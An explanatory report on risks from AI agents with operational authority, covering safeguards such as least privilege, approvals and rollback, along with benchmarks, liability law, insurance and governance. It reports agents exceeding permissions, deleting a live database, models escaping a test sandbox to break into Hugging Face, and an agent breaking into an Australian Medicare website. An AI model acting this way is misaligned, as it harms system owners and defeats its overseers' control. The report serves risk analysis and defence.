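In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions or interfered with monitoring, but these do not establish that many copies of a model share a harmful goal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) judged that most risks to organisations at the time came from unreliable agents rather than strategic deception. It added that this could change as models become more capable, and models have improved a great deal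 since.

Copies of the same model may not act together. Agents at different companies have different instructions, tools and information, so they may behave differently even if they run on the same model. The copies' similarity can also help people, because a harmful tendency found in one copy is a warning about all of them, and the provider can then withdraw the model everywhere. This only works if the model does not hide the tendency during tests, and a sudden withdrawal could itself interrupt thousands of services.

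### What experts expect

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged 24 types of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They could see the other participants' ratings and reasons before revising their own.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as before. With practical, affordable countermeasures, only five risks remained above 10%, but all 24, including risks from interacting agents, stayed above 5%. The average estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9%.

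These are judgements, and there are reasons to think they are too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. They also warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably correlated. For 18 independent risks with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

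The figures also cover much more than sudden disasters. One participant counted worldwide losses from scams, which could pass $100 billion without any infrastructure collapsing. So none of the figures is an estimate of how likely agents are to cause a long blackout.

The experts disagreed about interacting agents. One feared that society would come to depend on millions of agents so heavily that nobody could turn them off to find a problem. Another thought that interacting agents mainly make other risks worse, and that transparency and controls on individual systems could limit those risks. Such controls would help with many failures but could miss risks that arise across the whole system of agents.

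### Harm that agents could prevent

A fair estimate of the risk should also include the harm that agents prevent by repairing ordinary faults faster. Suppose outages cost a country $50 billion a year and agents reduce this by a tenth, saving $5 billion. If the agents also add a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, the expected cost is $1 billion a year, so the country gains on average. At a 5% chance, the savings and the expected cost are equal. Even at 1%, a country might decide against using the agents, because it can recover from many small losses more easily than from one very large one, and because the savings would not make up for deaths in a disaster.

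The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The agents in the SRE-Marathon experiment repaired very few faults when many occurred at once, but stronger models may do much better.

Keeping agents out of infrastructure also carries a risk. Thapa and colleagues point out that attackers can use AI without approval, while defenders have to follow procurement and safety rules. If an attacker's agents can exploit a new flaw within minutes, a power company that relies only on people to install patches may fix it too late.

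## How much authority should an agent get, and what limits the damage?

Both granting authority to AI agents and withholding it can do harm, and people who run or protect online services disagree about how much agents should have.

Some of the most cautious advice comes from six cyber agencies in five countries, in joint guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. But they also recommend human approval for system resets and for deleting critical records. These are not low-risk tasks, so the agencies apparently expect some organisations to go further than they advise. In a separate statement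 in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's authority as confidence in its safety grows.

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond first to every fault and page an engineer only when they get stuck. He is building a product to do this. He says companies set their alerts to go off only when a problem looks serious, because each alert may wake an engineer. An agent, he argues, could investigate thousands of weaker signals and find faults before customers notice them.

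Hochstein replied the next day that an on-call agent is an extremely complex automatic control system. It needs this complexity to handle many kinds of fault, but that also makes its behaviour harder for engineers to predict. He doesn't expect better models to solve this, since their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human. He predicts an outage in which engineers may have to fight agents that keep attempting repairs.

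Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about what an agent will do with a fault it can't fix. Tane expects it to call an engineer, whereas Hochstein worries that it will keep trying. How much this matters depends on the agent's permissions. Tane suggests starting with read access and one noisy alert, and he wants investigations to end in a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. An agent with only these powers can't make an outage worse by itself. But Tane's plan also allows some automatic fixes, and Hochstein's worry applies to those.

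Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an arrangement close to Tane's. An agent watches the company's system for testing and releasing software, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes are pull requests that an engineer reviews. A separate agent with an engineer's permissions can raise or lower the share of traffic a new feature receives. Faults in a testing system mostly delay programmers, so this experience is weak evidence about services that customers depend on directly.

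*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how agents in Microsoft's Azure network gain authority separately for each type of fault, after performing well for a minimum period. It reports that they resolve more than 90% of incidents involving well-understood faults without a person, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. Malik works for Microsoft and doesn't give the number of incidents, so the last claim is hard to judge. If there were 100 such repairs, the true rate of harm could still be 3%, but if there were 100,000, it would be below about 0.003%.

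### How each safeguard handles a wrong deletion

An agent asked to delete an old test database might pick a live customer database with a similar name. File and database tasks are among the riskier ones for agents. In an experiment reported in *RAIL Guard* (2026), 21.5% of agents' tool calls were unsafe in each of two areas, file and database work and system administration, compared with 10.6% across all areas.

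Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs. Here, the agent would get a credential that can delete only the test database, so the cloud provider would refuse the command. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, which would have made the forgotten token at PocketOS useless. *AOI* (2026), a design for cloud agents, divides the work among an observer that can't run commands, a probe that can't change anything, and an executor that can run only approved commands. None of these measures helps if the task requires permission to delete live databases.

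Users may not choose an agent's permissions well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote rules for an agent in advance and others approved its actions one at a time. In the initial sample, the rule writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the approvers. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points.

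An approval requirement stops the deletion until a person agrees. The six agencies advise that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent deciding for itself would not ask if it mistook a live database for a disposable one. The reviewer also needs the right information. A request to delete "db-7f3a" looks routine, but most reviewers would stop if it also showed that customers had used the database two minutes ago and that its newest backup was three months old.

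Approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

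A staged change starts with a small part of the system and continues only if that part still works. Staging would have confined a faulty update like CrowdStrike's to a few machines. A company can't usefully delete 1% of a database, but it can stage the deletion over time by blocking access first and deleting the data later. If it blocked the wrong database, the website would fail at once, and an engineer could restore access within minutes. The wait has to be longer than the longest gap between uses, because a database needed only for the monthly billing run could look unused for weeks.

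Rate limits cap how many changes an agent can make in a given time, and automatic stops suspend it when something looks wrong. Neither would have prevented the deletion, which takes a single command, but they could have protected the company's other databases if the agent had repeated the mistake. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the small groups of programs that make up a cloud service) before an automatic check flagged the command. In Malik's system, agents that fail too often at one type of repair lose the authority to make it, and a general rise in failures can restrict all agents to giving advice.

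Such a stop would also help in Hochstein's scenario, because engineers would no longer have to work against the agents. But limits on individual agents aren't enough when many agents share a system. If fifty agents can each make two changes an hour, the system may receive a hundred changes an hour, so it also needs a limit on total changes.

Isolation prevents an agent in one system from reaching another. An agent in a test environment with no connection to production couldn't have deleted the live database, even with a valid credential. Isolation also limits how far errors spread. Blocking agents from writing to the logs keeps them from altering the record of their actions. The main drawback is upkeep, because engineers have to configure each new capability, as Anthropic points out.

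Isolation can also fail. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, OpenAI models in a hacking test exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards it normally uses.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores the saved version if a health check then fails. In *SREGym* (2026), a test on live demonstration services, the agent with the highest repair rate succeeded because it undid failed attempts and tried again. Rollback can also be the repair. In a case Tian and colleagues describe, Keep-agent undid a faulty release about three minutes after it appeared, and the service recovered within another five minutes.

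A deletion is harder to reverse because the old data is no longer on the system. The company needs backups that the agent's credential can't delete, or a delay like the one Railway introduced. Even with a nightly backup, it could lose up to a day of bookings. A change also gets harder to roll back once other agents have responded to it, because undoing it may break what they have built.

If these measures fail, people need a manual fallback, a way to stop the agents and restore the service themselves. After the deletion, engineers would revoke the agent's credential and restore the backup by hand, while other staff worked from a printed list of bookings. This can shorten the time customers go without service. It also helps during an outage at the model provider, which the other measures do little about.

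Several measures protect better than one, but a single cause can defeat more than one of them. Suppose the company's inventory wrongly lists the live database as a test copy. An administrator then grants permission to delete it, the prompt describes it as a test copy, and the reviewer approves. Blocking access to the database before deleting it would still expose the error, because customers' requests would fail regardless of how the database was listed.

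### Do agents know when not to act?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should stop. It uses 263 pairs of tasks with simulated tools. An agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that makes completing it wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts scores zero.

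The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. Similarly, blast radius had a weak effect in UnderspecBench. Some agents noticed the problem too late. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook, several cancelled before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

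These results support Hochstein's doubt that an agent will reliably call for help. However, few of the tasks resemble server repair, and stronger models have come out since. The scores also understate how often agents avoided harm, because Liu and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the agent held back but did not clearly say so. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped.

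Another approach is to let separate software decide whether an agent's proposal goes ahead. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, try each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the system. They estimate its blast radius as

*B* = Σ *w* × *p*

where the sum covers nearby services, *w* is a service's share of traffic and *p* is the fraction of the simulation in which the repair makes it worse. They then calculate a confidence score,

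1 − (*B*/*B*max)(1 − *r*)

where *B*max is the largest blast radius among the proposed repairs and *r* is how easily someone can undo the repair, from 0 to 1. A repair goes ahead automatically if it scores at least 0.6, and otherwise a person decides.

The researchers introduced each of five kinds of fault into a demonstration social network 100 times. When a language model's repairs went straight to the service, 25.6% of previously healthy services got worse. Adding the trial and the score cut that share to 5.2% and raised the recovery rate from 64% to 87.4%. The trial took about eight seconds, but the software sent 35% of repairs to a person. Restricting the model to five types of repair, a simpler measure, accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage. On its own, it lowered the share of services that got worse to 14.2%.

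The score can make a risky repair look safe when a much worse one is on the list, because it compares the repairs with each other. A restart with an *r* of 0.1 scores 0.1 if it is the only proposal, and goes to a person. If the model also proposes a repair with three times the blast radius, the same restart scores 0.7 and goes ahead. The copy also can't reveal a wrong diagnosis, so a harmless-looking repair of the wrong service may still go ahead.

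### Acting, escalating, waiting or doing nothing

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, treat repair as a choice between acting, escalating to a person, gathering more evidence and deliberately doing nothing. Their software tries to

maximise E[reward], subject to E[false repairs] ≤ ε

where E means the expected value, ε is a limit that the operator sets, and a false repair is one that fails or makes things worse. A successful repair earns 1 point, a partial repair or an escalation earns 0, and a false repair costs a penalty. If the penalty is 4 points, acting is worthwhile only when success is more than four times as likely as failure.

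Before acting, the software also checks a repair's blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty separately, and rejects the repair if it fails any of the three checks. A single score could rate clearing a cache and restarting a database the same because they may be equally likely to work, even though a restart is much harder to undo. In one test, the connection to a payment service failed. The usual repair, a restart, could have corrupted payments in progress. The software rejected it as too hard to reverse and drained the service's connections instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

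| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Risk checks, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full method reduced false repairs by 39% compared with the runbook, probably mostly by handing cases to people rather than by choosing much better repairs. The constraint counts false repairs as a share of all decisions, including escalations. If the table does the same, the method's 11.2% rate means that at least 17.6% of the decisions it didn't escalate were false repairs, which is close to the runbook's 18.3%.

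It still mattered which cases the software escalated. When the researchers adjusted four other methods to escalate about 34% of decisions, their false-repair rates were 13.8–14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the full method. However, the operator's limit was less firm than the formula suggests, because the actual false-repair rate exceeded it. The rate was 11.2% with a limit of 10% and 7.8% with a limit of 5%.

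Dai and colleagues' test bed was much simpler than a real operations centre, with one demonstration ticket-booking application, 11 types of fault and 12 possible repairs. Each fault affected one service, and the researchers ran each repair in a separate copy, which they then reset, so the tests couldn't show how repairs affect one another. The training data came from a simulated operator that followed a formula. Incidents that a person resolved after escalation counted as successes. The paper doesn't report how often the software gathered evidence or did nothing, so the value of those two options is unclear.

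### What the safeguards cost

An outage lasts longer if the agent must wait for a human to approve its repair. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, so waiting costs $10,000. If 5% of the agent's repairs would be harmful and the reviewer catches half of those, approval prevents harm in 2.5% of repairs. The wait is then worthwhile only if a harmful repair costs more than $400,000 on average. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful repairs, as in Anthropic's experiment, that threshold rises to about $1.5 million. A needless restart rarely costs that much, but deleting a customer database might. Deletions are also rarely urgent, so waiting for approval usually costs almost nothing.

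Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions may also help them stay attentive. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that people who review agents' code approve more of it over time and write 28% fewer comments. This could partly reflect justified trust, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they at least seem to read them. A company could therefore ask for approval of a whole repair plan and then use permissions to restrict the agent to that plan.

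Escalation has a similar problem because engineers have limited time. The software that Dai and colleagues built escalates less when engineers are busy. It escalated 27.8% of decisions when they were at 50% of their maximum load, but only 2.8% at 80%. This saves their attention, but engineers are busiest during a large outage, when a wrong repair may do the most harm. Postponing non-urgent changes at such times may be safer than letting agents make more decisions alone.

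Standardisation makes most safeguards less work. A company with 200 databases can use one permission template and rehearse one recovery procedure, and engineers can move between teams without learning a new system. But a mistake in the template affects all 200 databases. Introducing the template in stages limits this risk if the mistake shows up quickly, but not if it stays hidden until someone needs the backups.

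Using different models or providers reduces the risk of a single shared flaw, but each addition needs its own tests, credentials and trained staff. It may also add little independence, since different models share many of their errors. Running the same model several times is cheaper but adds even less. Malik's system requires several separate runs to agree before critical decisions, which can catch an occasional error but not one that the model makes every time. For a company worried about wrong deletions, a backup that no agent can delete is probably worth adding before a second model, because it works whichever model makes the mistake.

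## Who answers for what an agent does?

When an AI agent does damage despite these safeguards, asking who is responsible can mean asking what caused the harm, who authorised the action, or who has to explain it and pay for it. At PocketOS, the agent's wrong guess caused the deletion, nobody had authorised the agent to touch production, and the founder had to explain the loss to his customers. Amazon's "user error" account of the Kiro outage dealt mainly with how the agent came to have permission.

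An agent can easily cause damage through an action no one specifically authorised, because people authorise a goal and leave the method open. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which only the user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. An employee who sets a sensible goal may never have considered the action that does the damage.

### One deletion through a delegation chain

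Suppose a retailer's employee asks the company's agent to cut storage costs. The agent tells a sub-agent to look for unused files. The sub-agent finds old backups that a supplier manages and asks the supplier's agent to remove them. That agent sends a delete command to a cloud service, using the supplier's credential. The backups held the only copy of tax records that the retailer must keep for years.

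| Link in the chain | What the record shows | What the person or company can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A request to cut storage costs | "I never asked for a deletion" |
| Retailer's agent | A search for unused files | The search matched the request |
| Retailer's sub-agent | A removal request from the retailer's account | The files looked unused, and the supplier could have objected |
| Supplier's agent | A request from a genuine customer | Customers may delete their own backups |
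| Cloud service | A valid command from the supplier | The supplier had permission to delete |

Every log entry is accurate, but no single company's log is enough to trace the deletion back to the employee who started the task. The retailer's two agents share an account, so its log may not show which of them chose the backups. The supplier can see which customer sent the request, but not which employee started the task or what that person wanted. The cloud service can see only that the request came from the supplier. An investigator would need the logs from all three companies and some way to match their entries.

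The knowledge that could have prevented the mistake is also divided. Customers may not know a model's weaknesses, and Reed and colleagues point out that its developer doesn't know how they will use it. They argue that regulators should keep the company using the AI primarily responsible but also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Here, the retailer could have marked the tax records as protected, and the supplier could have kept deleted backups for a month. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), which draws on interviews with AI companies and researchers, finds no settled framework for dividing responsibility along such a chain.

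### What identities and shared records would add

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems outside the agent that could restore much of the trail from an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for them. Identity binding would verify the identity of a person or company and link it to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can have different users and tools. Certificates attached to the ID could record which tools that copy can use and how much autonomy someone has authorised.

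In the retailer's case, each request could also carry a record of who gave the original permission, for what purpose and until when. If the employee's permission covered only temporary files, the supplier's software could refuse to delete backups. Even a single reference number, copied into every log along the chain, would let an investigator match the entries.

The companies could keep people's identities private. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold them and might disclose them only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. But people can strip identifying data from a message, and many online accounts are linked only to a pseudonym. An ID is also useful only if other companies' systems recognise it. A single company can impose a common log on its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that it can no longer impose such controls once its agents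 deal with those of other organisations.

Better records would help more with establishing who authorised an action than with explaining what caused it. They could show that the sub-agent picked the backups, but not why the model classified them as unused. They also depend on agents using the official channels, and an agent that breaks into a website can avoid identifying itself.

### How the law assigns the cost

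Most of the relevant court decisions concern chatbots or older automation, so it is still uncertain how courts will treat agents with operational authority.

The company that uses the agent is the most obvious target for a claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The damages were only about C$650, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. California's Civil Code has barred a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

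Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeability is central to it. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. That argument becomes a weaker defence as incidents become public. After the PocketOS incident, a company can hardly claim that nobody could have expected an agent to delete a production database.

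Negligence law may still leave much of the harm from an outage uncompensated. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 in profit it would have made by processing more metal during the power cut. English courts generally don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the victim. If an agent brought down a large cloud service, many affected businesses would lose only money, and those without a contract with the provider might recover nothing.

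Even if a business has a contract, the contract may limit how much it can recover. Delta Air Lines put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update, which involved no AI agent, at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim, to which such a cap may not apply. Few small firms could afford a similar lawsuit.

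Contracts can also make a company liable for undoing an automated action. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led conventional trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the deals were valid and that reversing them broke the contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew, since the program could only follow the rules he had written. This test is harder to apply to a language-model agent, which may choose an action that no programmer considered. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law, which has legal force only in countries that adopt it. It avoids this difficulty by making the user responsible for an automated system's deals, unless the other party knew or should have realised that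 the system was acting in an unintended way.

Product liability focuses on the manufacturer rather than the user, and the victim has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A patient injured because a defective agent shut down hospital equipment could claim, but a company like PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database.

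### The Medicare breach and the duty to notify

Victims can use these routes only if they find out what happened. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with data on health spending. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had difficulty finding the figures and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". The agent got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

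OpenAI had therefore authorised the research but not the break-in. A weakness in the website also contributed by letting visitors run instructions on the server without a password. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

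Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
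| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

A rule requiring companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks, but still only to eight weeks after the breach. The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI discovered it only when it reviewed billions of past runs, after the separate break-in at Hugging Face had come to light in July. Reporting deadlines therefore help much less if the company isn't watching its agents closely.

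The email also went to the wrong place and was incomplete. It sat unread for a day and a half, and it stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that credentials were accessed, but the company's public statement of September 28 listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so a useful rule would require corrections as well as a first report and name an office that must receive them.

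OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted the recommendation, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty.

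It is less clear whether anyone will face a penalty. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually depend on a person's intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend the access. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop the models they develop from doing harm. Prosecutors could then focus on a company's precautions rather than its intent.

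Private claims would be difficult too. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by an Australian law firm, mentions a claim for serious invasion of privacy as one option for individuals, but the agent apparently accessed no personal information. The firm also advises organisations to protect themselves through contracts. A contract can protect an organisation against its supplier, but Services Australia had not contracted for the agent that broke in.

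### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurance can pay for a loss even when nobody is clearly at fault, but insurers rely on their customers having losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an agent. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, they will exceed $20 million in only about one year in 700.

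Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a model they all use, which has a 0.5% chance each year of making the same harmful change everywhere. The insurer would still pay about $10 million a year on average, but it would owe $1 billion if that change happened.

To be sure it can pay all claims, the insurer has to keep far more money in reserve, and investors want a return on that money. If they want 5% a year on reserves beyond the insurer's expected payments, the premium rises from about $10,500 per company to about $60,000, although no company's own risk has changed. Adding customers doesn't help, because each one that uses the same model adds another $1 million to the worst case. The insurer can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but they may already have taken on the same risk from the insurer's competitors.

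Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI, citing the risk of many losses at once. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could bear a $400 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

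In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no policy approved by state regulators to replace the lost cover. The count doesn't show what share of businesses the exclusions affect. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have also spread to professional liability policies and that most customers haven't checked theirs.

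A broad exclusion removes cover for ordinary, isolated accidents as well as for simultaneous ones. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that such exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An insurer could instead cover AI losses but cap its total payment for any one shared cause. Insured companies would then bear most of the cost of a large common failure.

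Exclusions also give companies a new reason to argue about what caused a loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. If an engineer approves an agent's mistaken command, the insurer benefits from attributing the loss to AI, while the company benefits from calling it human error. Without a record of what the agent proposed and what the engineer saw, neither side can easily prove its case.

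Some firms are trying to price the risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring could give Harbor the loss data that insurers lack. But if all its customers rely on the same monitoring software, one flaw could leave Harbor owing payouts to all of them at once.

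## Who can act on risks that no single organisation sees?

A company can restrict its own AI agents, but it cannot choose its competitors' models, learn about failures they keep to themselves, or stop their agents during a shared outage. That would take an organisation that sees across many companies, such as a regulator, an industry body or a large platform. An insurer can refuse to cover a fault that affects a thousand companies at once, but neither the insurer nor any one of those companies can prevent it.

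### Three governance tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. The telephone company Telstra, for example, has trialled agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware. In the second tier, several organisations accept shared rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by a platform. Aviation works this way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because the two national regulators involved follow the same international framework. In the third tier, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet, and nobody has authority over all of them.

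| Who governs | Failures that appear | What a company can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Garbled handoffs, spreading errors, false agreement between similar agents | Nothing inside the system, though it still relies on outside suppliers |
| Several, with shared rules | Terms that mean different things at two companies, overused shared resources, collusion | Inspect other companies' agents, or undo a commitment that another company has accepted |
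| No one | Fake identities, poisoned public tools, agents that copy themselves and outlive their task | Find out who it is dealing with, or stop a failure that spreads through public infrastructure |

Each tier also has the failures of the tiers before it. In the first tier, one organisation can at least act on all of its failures. During the AWS outage of October 2025, AWS owned every part of the system, so its engineers could turn off the automation that was removing healthy servers.

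A company needs other organisations' cooperation to find problems that arise between their systems. Suppose a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent both use a field called "deadline", but one means the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other means the day they arrive. Each agent passes its own company's tests. An agreed definition or a joint test would expose the mismatch, but neither company can impose these on the other.

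When no one governs a system, it is difficult even to count its participants. Security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could confirm only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents. If a thousand agents there recommend a tool, they may all belong to one person. Technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents.

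A company can also change tiers without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for people, and customers start sending their own agents, the company is now dealing with software it knows nothing about.

The tiers are less useful for agents that never interact. A hundred companies may each govern all their own agents, which puts them in the first tier, and still lose every agent when a shared model provider fails. Reid and colleagues do count shared models as a risk in every tier, and add that a company in the second tier can't see which models the others use unless the shared rules require disclosure.

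### Why companies choose the same supplier

Companies can become too dependent on one supplier even if each understands the risk. Suppose a supplier is $1,500 a year cheaper than its rivals but has a 1% chance each year of a major failure. Repair crews are scarce, so a failure costs each customer $1,000 for every company affected. If 100 companies use the supplier, a failure costs each of them $100,000.

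The hundredth company to join saves $1,500 and takes on an expected loss of $1,000, so it benefits from joining. But it also raises the loss of each of the other 99 companies by $1,000 if the failure happens, which adds $990 to their combined expected loss. The total expected cost of its decision is $1,990, more than the $1,500 it saves.

If *n* companies use the supplier, their combined gain in dollars is

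1,500*n* − 10*n*²

This is greatest when *n* is 75. Some sharing is therefore worthwhile, but companies that consider only their own costs will share too much. The best number would be below 75 if the failure also hurt people who had no say in the choice, such as a hospital's patients.

### What finance does about shared risk

Banking regulators have long experience with this problem. Rules for single firms, called microprudential, are meant to ensure that each bank can survive its own losses, but they can miss dangers that banks create together. When prices fall, a careful bank sells risky assets to protect itself. If every bank does this, prices fall further and the banks have to sell more. System-wide rules, called macroprudential, deal with this combined effect. Agents could produce a similar effect if a cloud region slowed down and every company's agent sensibly moved its work to the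 same second region.

Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in their own names, have applied this approach to agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, begin with a single agent. A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money it would then lose, and the amount owed. For an agent, the equivalent is

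expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Banks also hold capital, a reserve of their own money, against losses larger than expected. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. Capital works because the reserve and the loss are both money, and later income can make up for the loss. A company can set money aside for compensation, but that won't restore the only copy of a medical record.

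They then consider many agents that share a model, and the earlier insurance example illustrates their result. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a loss, an average of about 19 have a loss in the worst 1% of years. If half of each company's risk comes from a model they all use, that average rises to just over 500. Increasing the number of companies to 10,000 lowers the share with a loss in the worst years from 1.9% to 1.3% if they are independent, but leaves it at about 50% if they share the model. A shared model also attracts attackers, because the reward for breaking it grows with the number of users while the effort required may not.

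Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and detection cannot remove this shared risk. They want to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. They also show mathematically that companies, left to themselves, invest too little in prevention, and that the shortfall is larger for companies whose failures would spread further.

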